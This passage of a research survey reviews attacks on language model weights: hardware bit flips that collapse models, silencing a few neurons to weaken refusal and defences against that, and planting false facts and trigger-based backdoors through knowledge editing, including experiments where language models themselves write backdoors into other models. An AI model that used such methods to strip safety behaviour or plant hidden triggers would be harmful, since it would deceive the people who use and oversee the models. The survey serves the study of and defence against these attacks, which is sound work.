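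All 64 of AttentionBreaker's bits transferred to the models built on Llama-2-7B, at least halving accuracy on image questions, and 62 or 63 did so in the models built on Mistral-7B. Only four of the 64 bits from the grey-box method had this effect in the Llama-based models, and only one did in the Mistral-based models. According to the paper's introduction, transferred flips cut accuracy by at least half, but for most of the methods this is true of only a few bits or none.

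Four bits is still more than the single bit from that list that halved Llama-2-7B's own accuracy. The vision-language models are not necessarily more fragile, because their questions had open-ended answers. A broken model could therefore score zero, whereas on a four-choice exam it would still get a quarter right by chance.

Bit flips rarely transferred to models built on Gemma-2-2B. Only the 2019 method found any that halved these models' accuracy, and only five or six out of 64 did so. This is the least certain part of the study, because the Gemma-based models named in the text differ from those in the results.

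These results agree with Yu and colleagues' finding that super weights stay in the same positions when a developer fine-tunes a model. But each model has its own quantization scale, so the same flip can change a weight by a different amount. An effect that depends on fine details of the weights would probably carry over less well than a collapse.

### From software to memory chips

A researcher working in software can flip any bit without changing anything else, but someone using Rowhammer can flip bits only in the weak memory cells of a particular machine and may disturb other data in the process.

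An attack is therefore much less likely to succeed if it needs many flips. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of achieving each flip. An attack that needs one flip would then succeed half the time, one that needs four would succeed 6% of the time, and one that needs fourteen would succeed 0.006% of the time. An attack that needs fifty would practically never succeed. The odds are much better when flipping any one of many bits would work. *SBFA* found 40 bits in Qwen3-14B that were each enough to ruin its MMLU score. Even if an attacker had only a 1% chance of flipping each of these, they would have about a one-in-three chance of flipping at least one. On this reasoning, collapse and runaway output length are much more plausible as hardware attacks than fluent wrong answers or an agent's hidden preference for a vendor.

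*TFL* came closest to a physical test. The researchers searched 8 gigabytes of DDR3, by then an old generation of memory, and found about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip, or about one in 12,500. They say they made their chosen flips on this machine and also tested a newer DDR4 module, but they report no separate results for either. A model with 8 billion weights fills 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, so it could not have fitted in that memory alongside an operating system. The hardware work is good evidence that such memory has many weak cells, but it does not demonstrate an attack on a running language model.

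In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, a position is a place in the model's list of weights. The weight's location in physical memory depends on the machine and on the software that loads the model, so an attacker would have to find it separately for each target.

None of these difficulties affects an attacker who can write to memory directly, like the one in Eclypsium's demonstration. Such an attacker can change bits as easily as a researcher can, so the simulated results apply almost unchanged. But they have little reason to limit themselves to four or fifty flips when they could rewrite whole matrices, so for them the studies mainly show how small an effective edit can be.

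### Larger and newer models

The largest model in any of these studies has 32 billion weights, and most have between 7 and 14 billion. Many are also old. All three language models in the November 2026 comparison came out in 2023 or 2024. These limits matter less for phones and other small devices, which Xu and colleagues have in mind, because such devices have room only for small models and often lack error correction.

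Within the range tested, a model's size gives little protection. *SBFA*'s shortlist contained 53 fatal bits for the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, 15 for the 4-billion version and 40 for the 14-billion version. Searching the largest version took 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 12 for the smallest. Qin and colleagues made a 72-billion-weight model collapse, but they used a far bigger edit, so their result doesn't show that a single flip could ruin a model of that size.

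Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which Xu and colleagues leave as an open question. They tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, a flip inside one expert directly affects only the tokens that pass through it. If a model sends each token through 8 of 128 experts, chosen evenly, a damaged expert handles one token in 16. A reply of 100 tokens would still almost certainly include some that the expert had handled, and those can affect every later token. Xu and colleagues note that some systems load experts into memory only when they need them, so an attacker may struggle to find a given weight, and a flip may not last.

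A mixture-of-experts design does not make a model immune to bit flips. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the largest model that Yan and colleagues tested, two flips made 98% of replies run to the length limit. Those flips were outside the experts, in a part of the model that every token passes through. Galil and colleagues ruined another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with two sign flips. However, two examples are too few to show much about how the fragility of these models compares with that of dense models.

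None of these studies offers direct evidence about the strongest closed models. The weights of these models are secret, so only the companies that own them can run the white-box tests. The models also run mostly on data-centre GPUs, where nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer flip.

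## How concentrated refusal behaviour is

Refusal is a language model's tendency to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers teach it mainly through alignment training, a later stage that rewards preferred replies. If refusal depends on a few neurons, a small weight edit could remove it and leave the model otherwise normal, but removing it should take a large edit or damage other abilities if much of the network is involved.

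A reply is a refusal if it withholds the harmful help requested, whatever its wording. Both "I can't help with that" and a paragraph that only explains why the act is illegal are refusals. Many experiments use narrower definitions, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

### Neurons that react and neurons that matter

A neuron can be active whenever a model refuses and still not help cause the refusal, so researchers have to intervene to find causes. Silencing a neuron shows whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Activation patching, which copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another, shows whether the neuron is enough to cause the behaviour.

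Many neurons that react strongly do not affect the model's behaviour. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. For each behaviour, they silenced 50 candidate neurons. This affected the model's refusal of harmful requests and its correction of users' false claims, but not the other six behaviours, which included arithmetic, factual recall and the choice of language.

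To measure refusal, the researchers used the gap between the model's scores for first words typical of refusing, such as "Sorry", and of complying, such as "Sure". Silencing the 50 neurons narrowed the gap by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When the researchers patched activations from harmful prompts into those 50 neurons, the model refused all six harmless requests they tried. These neurons help to cause refusals, at least in this model.

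### From thousands of neurons to one

Two studies from 2024 put the share of neurons involved at a few per cent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Wei and colleagues found that removing about 3% weakened alignment but preserved general abilities, according to Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, a study from Apple. In Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, these shares would be about 17,500 and 10,500.

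Later estimates are mostly lower. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) attributes safety to less than 1% of a model's parameters, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier results of between 0.2% and 3% of neurons. Researchers have also reported that intervening on very few neurons can suppress refusal, and in the Apple study one neuron was enough.

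These figures don't all measure the same thing, so the downward trend is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks. The 2025 study counts parameters and finds most of the relevant ones in self-attention layers, which have no feed-forward neurons. Chen and colleagues measured how many neurons are enough to produce safe behaviour, while the removal studies measured how few are enough to disrupt it. The second number can be far smaller, because disabling a few neurons can disrupt behaviour that many other parts of the model produce.

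Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlap significantly with those most important for helpfulness, so "safety neurons" are not necessarily reserved for safety. However, safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns.

### What remains after silencing fifty neurons

The same Qwen3-4B experiment provides the best evidence against extreme concentration. Liu and colleagues silenced the 50 neurons (0.014% of the total) by setting their output weights to zero, then gave the edited model 520 harmful prompts. About 80% of the replies changed form. In 296 cases (57%), a standard refusal became a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, often with a discussion of legal consequences. Only three replies counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

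The paper concludes that these neurons control the form of a refusal but not whether the model refuses. That holds for most of the replies, but another 96 (18%) changed from a refusal to something unclear. For example, when asked to deny climate change, the edited model began an article titled "The Climate Change Myth". At most 81% of the replies were therefore clear refusals or warnings.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that alignment training adds a thin layer of standard refusal phrases on top of a broader habit of warning about harm, which the model learned earlier from ordinary text. The warnings continued even after they silenced 500 neurons. Different harms also seem to involve partly different neurons. When the team repeated the search with prompts about suicide, a third of the top 50 neurons changed, and silencing the original 50 made the model's refusals firmer for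 7 of 17 such prompts.

Unit 42, the research group at the authors' employer, Palo Alto Networks, draws a stronger conclusion. It describes refusal as located in a thin layer that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. Its summary omits the finding that most of the altered replies were still refusals, and recommends the company's own filtering product.

The Apple study also included Qwen3-4B, and its result seems to contradict this one, but both can be right because the two teams changed different neurons in different ways. One group of neurons may shape the wording of a refusal while another neuron influences whether the model refuses.

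The effect of silencing neurons also varies across models. Silencing 50 neurons narrowed the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. The last result doesn't prove that refusal is spread widely in Gemma-2-9B, because attention layers or other neurons could still control it. Together, the experiments suggest that in some models a few neurons have a great deal of control over refusal, while the knowledge that a request is harmful is much more widely spread.

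### Before alignment training

Alignment training may not create these neurons. Kazemi and colleagues examined the base versions of four Qwen3 models, from before alignment training. In each one, the neuron they had identified in the finished model already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

The neuron reacted at different points in the base and aligned models. In three of the base models it reacted to harmful words, such as "bomb", and in the fourth it reacted as the model began its continuation. In the aligned versions it reacted strongly where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Kazemi and colleagues infer that alignment training connects an existing signal to refusal.

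Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment training. Every change above their threshold was in the attention layers, and none was in the neurons they had identified, though smaller changes elsewhere could still matter in combination. The base model already slightly preferred refusing, with a gap of about 4, compared with 16 after alignment training. It may have learned this preference from warnings and refusals in ordinary text.

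Kazemi and colleagues ran 20,000 text samples through the models to see what activated the neurons. In four Qwen models, the neurons activated most strongly on sexual or age-restricted material. The neuron in Llama-3.1-70B activated on words suggesting organised crime, such as "conspired" and "orchestrated". But the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B did not activate when a user asked where to find "a murder of crows", so it was not just matching an alarming word.

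### One neuron as a detector

A neuron that responds to harmful requests can also be used to detect them. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful, and compared the neurons with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with eight billion weights. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

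| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.975 | 90.2% | 83% | 5% |
| One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 90.2% | 95% | 15% |
| One neuron in Qwen3-32B | 0.906 | 83.3% | 77% | 16% |

The best neuron matches the classifier's accuracy, catching more harmful prompts but raising more false alarms. The weakest neuron, in Qwen3-1.7B, had an AUROC of 0.853. The neurons' accuracy figures are probably slightly too high, because they use the alarm threshold that worked best, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance.

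Such a detector needs almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the activation. However, someone who can edit that neuron's weights could also disable the detector, while a separate classifier would keep working. Chen and colleagues likewise used safety neurons to detect unsafe output before the model generated it. Detection requires only correlation, so a detector's accuracy is not evidence that its neuron causes refusals.

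### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Many experiments identify refusals by searching for stock phrases. Kazemi and colleagues avoided this because a reply can begin with "I'm sorry" and then provide the harmful content, or refuse without using a stock phrase. They used two language models as judges, one to identify coherent replies that didn't refuse and the other to identify unsafe content.

*Perturbation Probing* shows how much the method of judging replies matters. With the same model and the same number of silenced neurons, it reports 3 compliant replies out of 520 in its main test but 12 out of 14 in a smaller one. The smaller test used only the first 60 tokens of each reply and appears to have had no category for warnings, so a reply that explained the law without first saying "I'm unable to assist" may have counted as compliant.

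Graded scores avoid some of these problems. StrongREJECT, a widely used test, scores each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful one, so a low score can mean the model is incompetent. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-trained version 0.64, probably because the base version is worse at following instructions. They also compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests on tampered models. The correlations were between 0.54 and 0.71, so another test could rank some defences differently.

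Papers are also often unclear about whether the researchers changed a model's weights or its activations. Kazemi and colleagues altered activations in a running model but conclude that safety is "not robustly distributed across model weights". *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the later version of Chen and colleagues' study, also relies on patched activations. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attack in one place as acting on a model's parameters and in another as suppressing activations while the model runs.

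Run-time experiments can still reveal what causes refusal, but unless they simply silence part of the model's activity, they don't show that a small weight edit could have the same effect.

### Training a model to refuse without its main neurons

Developers can try to make refusal less concentrated. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) freezes the neurons most important for refusal. The aim is for other neurons to learn to refuse too, as a backup.

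SafeNeuron chooses its neurons once, but the important neurons can change as training changes the weights. Gao and colleagues therefore update the list every 200 training steps in their own method, NeuronGuard. They run the model on each harmful request twice, once normally and once with the listed neurons silenced, and train it to reduce

L = −log p(refusal) − log p′(refusal) + D(p′, p)

Here p is the normal model's output distribution, p′ is the distribution with the neurons silenced, and D measures how far apart the two are. The silenced neurons cannot reduce the second term, so training has to make the other neurons produce refusals. As new neurons become important, they are added to the list and silenced too.

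The table shows how often three models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests after an attack that removes neurons.

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

When Gao and colleagues replaced NeuronGuard's updated list with a fixed one, the figure for Llama rose from 4% to 29%, so updating the list seems to matter. They ran SafeNeuron with its published settings, and tuning might have improved its results. NeuronGuard usually reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks less than SafeNeuron did, but on school maths Qwen scored 65% without a defence, 60% with SafeNeuron and 58% with NeuronGuard.

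Their theoretical guarantee is less convincing than these results. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α, and succeeds if any one attempt works:

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

If α is 1%, a model with 100 safety neurons has a 63% chance of being vulnerable, and one with 200 has an 87% chance. Under this formula, spreading refusal over more neurons makes a model easier to attack, which is the opposite of the method's aim. The proof relies on the assumption that neurons silenced in training can no longer be attacked. It doesn't model backups, so the case for NeuronGuard rests on the experiments.

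In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) silence the important neurons gradually during training, starting with the most important, and restore them all at the end. Silencing them all at once would remove most of the behaviour the training is trying to preserve. After an attack that removes neurons, four models had StrongREJECT scores between 0.71 and 0.81 without the defence and between 0.11 and 0.33 with it. Undefended Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71, so the Gemma 2 family is not immune to neuron removal, even though silencing 50 neurons had no effect on Gemma-2-9B. The defence was less effective against a second attack that selects neurons differently, and two defended models still scored 0.37 and 0.44.

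The trained models also became better at resisting manipulative prompts, which the training data did not include. This is useful, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because the training may have strengthened refusal in general as well as spreading it. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2% to 4% in one model and stayed the same or fell in the others. However, the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark, and the researchers counted refusals by matching keywords.

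*Fail-Closed Alignment* also reports that removing safety neurons weakened refusal less in its four retrained models than in the originals, and reduced accuracy on harmless tasks more. An attacker who removed enough neurons to weaken refusal would therefore be more likely to make the model perform noticeably worse.

### Resistance to retraining

Spreading refusal over more neurons may do little against an attacker who retrains the whole model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude this threat from their study. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench largely to measure it. TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering, eight of which are forms of retraining, and searches for the settings that do the most harm without reducing a model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth.

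All 21 open models tested, with up to eight billion weights, were vulnerable. The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, including five with published defences. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, did no better in a smaller set of tests. Even retraining on harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a company could weaken a model's refusals by accident.

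Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. One defence, RSN-Tune, grew out of the 2025 work on safety-specific neurons. On two of the three models, the average score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two other defences cut the Llama models' exam accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, and the models still produced harmful answers after tampering.

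Some defences worked against a weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned Booster, one of these defences, the tampered Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 instead of 0.56. The seven defences didn't include SafeNeuron, NeuronGuard or *Addition by Subtraction*, and TamperBench doesn't test the removal of a few neurons. Its results therefore aren't evidence for or against the claim that spreading refusal protects a model against small edits.

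## Planted facts and hidden triggers in model files

An attacker can spread an edited model by publishing a file that other people want to download. The methods for making such edits mostly come from knowledge editing, which researchers developed to correct models. For example, a model may name a chief executive who has since resigned, and retraining it to fix one name is slow and expensive. Knowledge editing instead changes one or a few weight matrices directly, so that the model gives the new name and, ideally, answers every other question as before. The same technique can replace a true answer with a false one.

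### Feed-forward blocks as memories

Knowledge editing treats a feed-forward block as a key-value memory, a view Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, a study from the security company Synacktiv, explains this in terms of individual neurons. A neuron's vectors g and u act as the key because they detect whether the input x contains a certain pattern. Its vector d is the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present.

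A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single fact, so editing methods usually use the block's whole list of activations, h, as the key. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". When the model processes "CEO of Apple", its activations form a key, and W_down turns that key into a value that leads to "Tim Cook". Changing W_down can make the same key lead to a different name.

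Some evidence for this view comes from an experiment Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the last word of the subject, while attention in later layers carried the answer to the end of the prompt. Trodet found much the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

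This shows that those blocks help to retrieve the fact, but not that the model stores it in one place. Li and colleagues could plant a backdoor almost equally well across a broad range of middle layers, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layers held the original information.

### What a rank-one change does

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on this finding. It adds a rank-one matrix to W_down, which is called W here for short:

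W′ = W + u vᵀ

When the block multiplies the new matrix by its activations, the result is

W′h = Wh + (v·h) u

The edit therefore adds the same vector, u, multiplied by the number v·h, which depends on the input. Suppose v·h is 1 for the question the editor wants to change, 0.8 for a rewording of it, 0.3 for another question about the same person and 0.01 for a question about cookery. The rewording then gets 80% of the change and the cookery question 1%. Adding 1% of the change seldom alters which token has the highest score, so the answer to the cookery question usually stays the same. If v·h is zero, the block's output doesn't change, even if the edit altered every weight in the matrix.

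In spaces with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost orthogonal. With 12,288 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√12288, or 0.009, in magnitude. But a model's activations are not random, and questions about related subjects produce similar ones, so an edit meant for one subject tends to affect answers about related subjects too.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues object in *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) that a ROME edit disturbs the model's internal representation of every input at least slightly, so there is no guarantee that performance will hold up, especially after many edits. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues cite studies in which repeated edits led to gradual and then catastrophic forgetting, or a few edits made perplexity collapse. A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the part of the change that would affect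 a chosen set of facts, which amounts to making v·h zero for them, but it does not guarantee that facts outside the set are unaffected.

These problems matter less to an attacker, who may need only one false answer, than to a model's maintainer, who may need thousands of corrections.

### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) used ROME to plant a falsehood in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, when asked who first set foot on the moon. The matrix that ROME edits in this model has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model's weights.

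The researchers worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool for proving where a model came from. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Only EleutherAI's own administrators could upload files under the real name, so the deception depended on users not noticing the missing letter. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security revealed what it had done.

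Huynh and Hardouin wrote that benchmarks could hardly detect such an edit. Their only evidence was that the edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, so it was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon landing. They didn't report how often the model named Gagarin when they reworded the question, or how many related facts the edit changed.

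The conclusion is probably still right. Even if a general-knowledge exam with 14,000 questions included one about the moon landing, one extra wrong answer would lower the score by 0.007 percentage points. To find the edit by questioning the model, someone has to ask about the altered fact and know the correct answer.

### From planted facts to backdoors

A planted fact gives everyone who asks the same wrong answer, so someone will eventually notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's output only when its trigger appears, but it is also harder to build by editing. The trigger has to work in any sentence, and the same word produces different activations in different sentences, so one key isn't enough. *BadEdit*, the first work to treat planting a backdoor as a knowledge-editing problem, used several keys for each trigger.

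Li and colleagues needed only 15 example texts to plant a trigger. Editing GPT-2 XL took two minutes and changed about 31 million of its 1.5 billion weights. The edit to GPT-J changed about 200 million. Both models then called every film review containing the trigger negative, whatever it said. On an unrelated question-answering test, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 44.5% to 44.3% and GPT-J's from 55.6% to 55.5%. When GPT-2 XL was instead retrained on 67,349 poisoned examples, the trigger worked about as often, but the model's question-answering score fell to 31.6%.

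Some of the figures are only weak evidence that the edit is harmless. Without the trigger, GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of reviews correctly both before and after the edit. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score could not have fallen much. Accuracy on prompts that included a few labelled examples is better evidence, and it was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

The backdoors also survived further training. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the full set of clean reviews, the trigger still worked every time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that backdoors planted by fine-tuning still worked 99% of the time after defenders retrained the models on their own data. Fine-tuning a downloaded model therefore may not remove a backdoor.

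Most of these tests asked a model to choose a label or complete a short statement, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how well BadEdit would work for more complex writing and other kinds of trigger. Research since BadEdit has partly answered this. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed MEGen, an editing method that plants backdoors in generated text. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) tied more complex behaviour to whole concepts, such as computer science, so no particular word is needed to trigger it.

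Synacktiv's study concerns triggers of this broader kind. Trodet imagines an attacker who edits an open model with 7 to 12 billion weights so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. He tested whether a model's activations distinguish four possible triggers from the surrounding text: the company's name, polite phrases, references to Harry Potter, and function names that suggest a remote connection. All four stood out clearly. The company's name stood out from nearly the first layer, but the function names did so only by the middle layers, presumably because earlier layers must first compute what the code does.

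Trodet tested only recognition. His experiments show that a model contains a signal to which someone could attach a backdoor, but he reports no weight edit, success rate or change in benchmark scores. The study is useful evidence that a filter for odd-looking strings would miss some triggers, but it doesn't show that the imagined attack works.

### Edits made by language models

Until recently, a person had to work out each edit. In November 2026 two groups tested whether a language model could do so, given only a description of the backdoor and access to the weights.

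In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to plant backdoors in other models by editing their weights. The editing models could not run the target model, compute gradients or see any test examples. All five planted a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits, in one case by changing only six weights. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a larger image classifier and with a language model that sorted news articles by topic. When the trigger was present, the edited language model assigned all 1,710 test articles to the wrong topic, compared with about 1% before the edit.

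Liu and colleagues let a cheaper model, DeepSeek Flash, run limited tests on its target and revise its work. In 18 attempts on three small language models, it planted a backdoor that made them label positive reviews as negative. The trigger worked 99.2% of the time on the kind of review used for the edit and 97.6% on another kind. On average, an attempt took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. In one attempt, it changed a single neuron and left the other 99.9995% of the weights alone.

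The table compares edits from three of these studies. The last column gives each model's accuracy without the trigger, measured on question answering for the first two models, news for the third and film reviews for the fourth.

| Edited model | Weights altered | Share of the model | Success with trigger | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31 million | 2% | 100% | 44.5%, 44.3% |
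| GPT-J | 200 million | 3% | 100% | 55.6%, 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 | 0.02% | 100% | 94.8%, 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6,144 | 0.0005% | 99.8% | 92.3%, 92.3% |

The two smallest edits are in models with about a billion weights or fewer, and each only had to swap one label for another. They show that an attacker no longer needs to be an expert to plant a simple backdoor, but not that a language model could plant a complicated behaviour in a large model.

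DeepSeek Flash's first edits often reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, such as the trigger symbol typed twice. On the worst of these variants, the error rate rose by 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. Revising the edits brought this increase below 4 points on average. But when Liu and colleagues took edits developed on short business reviews and tested them on longer film reviews, the increase averaged 9.9 points and reached 17 in one case. A defender might find a backdoor through such misfires, but would have to try strings that resemble the trigger without knowing what it is.

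Overall accuracy can also hide changes in a model's behaviour. On film and business reviews without the trigger, the edited Llama models misclassified 0.73 percentage points more of the positive reviews but 0.55 points fewer of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy fell by half the difference, or 0.09 points. That is about four fewer correct labels in roughly 4,090 reviews, although an average of 46.5 labels had changed. Reporting the two error rates separately would have made the shift easier to see.

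### Backdoors in a memory module

Some recent models have an actual memory in addition to their feed-forward blocks. DeepSeek's Engram design looks up short runs of tokens in a large table of learned entries and adds what it finds to the residual stream. If e is the retrieved entry and r is the residual-stream vector, then, apart from a final step that mixes in neighbouring tokens, the module computes

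α = σ( norm(r) · norm(W_k e) / √D )

update = α × W_o e

Here norm rescales a vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate, α, is large when the entry fits the context. The matrices W_k and W_o and the rescaling steps connect the memory to the rest of the model, and they make up a tiny part of it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, showed that changing these joining parts is enough to plant a backdoor. They built a small Engram model with 14.2 million weights that chose among five tools, and retrained only the joining parts. The model then chose the attacker's tool 90.3% of the time when the trigger was present, and 0.4% of the time on the same inputs without it. Ordinary accuracy fell from 100% to 98.5%. When the researchers also changed the table entries that the trigger looks up, its success rate rose to 96.6%.

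They then tested how this stronger version worked. Forcing the gate shut at the trigger cut the success rate to 0.3%, so the backdoor acted through the memory. Restoring the original gate values but keeping the altered W_o e left the success rate at 95%, while restoring the original W_o e but keeping the altered gate values reduced it to 9%. The edit worked mainly by changing what the memory contributes, and hardly depended on changes to the gate.

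Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a public model with 176 billion weights and a similar memory. An edit to the joining parts made its safeguards fail on 48% to 64% of test prompts with the trigger and on fewer than 1% without it. The edited model answered 84 of 100 harmless trivia questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The edit covered 0.019% of that model's weights, or 32.8 million, slightly more than Li and colleagues altered in GPT-2 XL. Finding the new values took training, so the edit is closer to a very restricted form of fine-tuning than to ROME. It changed neither the memory table nor the main body of the model, so checking only those two would miss the tampering. The team's verifier also covers the parts that join them, and it rejected the altered file before loading.

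### The stealth-edit theorem

Sutton and colleagues asked how likely a tester is to trigger a planted edit by accident. Their method rewrites one neuron rather than adding a rank-one matrix. The neuron responds to a single prompt and barely activates otherwise, so the edit has almost no effect on most inputs.

Normalization makes this possible. It gives the vectors that enter a block a roughly fixed length, so they lie on the surface of a sphere (or a stretched version of one). The rewritten neuron reacts only to vectors in a small cap around the trigger's vector. Whether other prompts fall inside the cap depends on how widely the model spreads its vectors over the sphere, which the researchers measure with an intrinsic dimension:

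n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y)·y ≥ δ )

Here x and y are the vectors of two prompts drawn independently at random, and P is the probability that they are too close to separate at threshold δ. If the vectors filled a d-dimensional ball evenly, n(0) would be exactly d. If they were all at one point, n would be −1 for any negative δ. In the models that Sutton and colleagues measured, the intrinsic dimension was typically far below the number of coordinates.

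The theorem states that the probability p of a random prompt setting off the edit satisfies

p ≤ 2^( −(1 + n(δ)) / 2 ), with δ = 2θ(θ − 2)

where θ sets the size of the cap. A short argument shows where this comes from. Take vectors of length 1 and let the neuron react to any vector within an angle a of the trigger, where cos a = 1 − θ. If two random prompts both set it off, they must lie within 2a of each other. The chance that both set it off is p², so p² can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are that close, which by definition is 2^−(1 + n). Taking the square root gives the theorem.

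In the experiments, θ was 0.005, which makes the angle a about 5.7 degrees. At most one random prompt in about 1,400 would set off the edit if n were 20, and at most one in 1.5 million if n were 40.

A second theorem covers an attacker who chooses the trigger at random, such as by adding typos to a sentence or putting an unrelated sentence before it. The same formula limits the chance that any fixed test prompt triggers the edit, with n now measured over the possible triggers. If this n were 40, a published set of 10,000 test prompts would have at most a 0.7% chance of containing one that triggers the edit.

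A high intrinsic dimension lets a maintainer fix one wrong answer without disturbing others, but it also lets an attacker plant one without testers noticing. Sutton and colleagues tested 1,000 corrections from each of two sets of factual prompts on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same set activated the neuron rewritten for each correction.

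The guarantee assumes that the tester's prompts come from a widely spread collection. Someone who suspects a particular subject and tries a hundred versions of one question is drawing from a narrow cluster, where the dimension n is low and the theorem gives the attacker little assurance. The dimension also has to be estimated. The published estimates used 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, or about 200 million pairs. Even if none of those pairs were close, the data would support a limit of only about one in 14,000, although the true rate could be far lower.

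The theorem also does not guarantee that the rest of the model behaves exactly as before, because it covers only whether the new neuron reacts. Losing the old neuron slightly changes the model's predictions on other prompts. Sutton and colleagues attribute most of the measured side effect in later layers to this loss. A defender who could run the original model alongside the edited one might therefore see small differences in the token probabilities without finding the trigger.

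### Undetectable to whom?

The paper's introduction calls stealth attacks "highly targeted and undetectable". A later passage says only that a specific trigger makes tampering extremely difficult to find "through conventional testing". The theorems support only this narrower claim, because they are about people who send prompts to a model and read the answers.

Comparing a model file with a trusted copy can reveal an edit regardless of its trigger or the intrinsic dimension. Changing even one weight changes the file's cryptographic hash, and a defender can list every altered weight by reading both files once. A tester who relies on prompts might need millions of them to have a fair chance of setting off the edit.

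The difference between two files can also reveal the subject of an edit. After a ROME edit, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves u vᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of v. Since v determines which inputs the edit affects, it carries information about the subject the attacker chose. Promptfoo's *LLM Edit Fingerprint Leak* (2026), which summarises research on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, describes this kind of fingerprint in edits made with ROME, MEMIT (a version of ROME for many facts at once) and AlphaEdit. It presents the fingerprint as a privacy risk, because an edit meant to remove sensitive information could expose it. The same fingerprint can help someone investigating a tampered model work out what was edited.

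All of this requires the authentic original file. PoisonGPT's original was public, so anyone who compared the file with EleutherAI's own would have found the edit immediately. But a user who believed that EleuterAI was the developer would have had no reason to look elsewhere, and a hash from the fake page would have matched the fake file.

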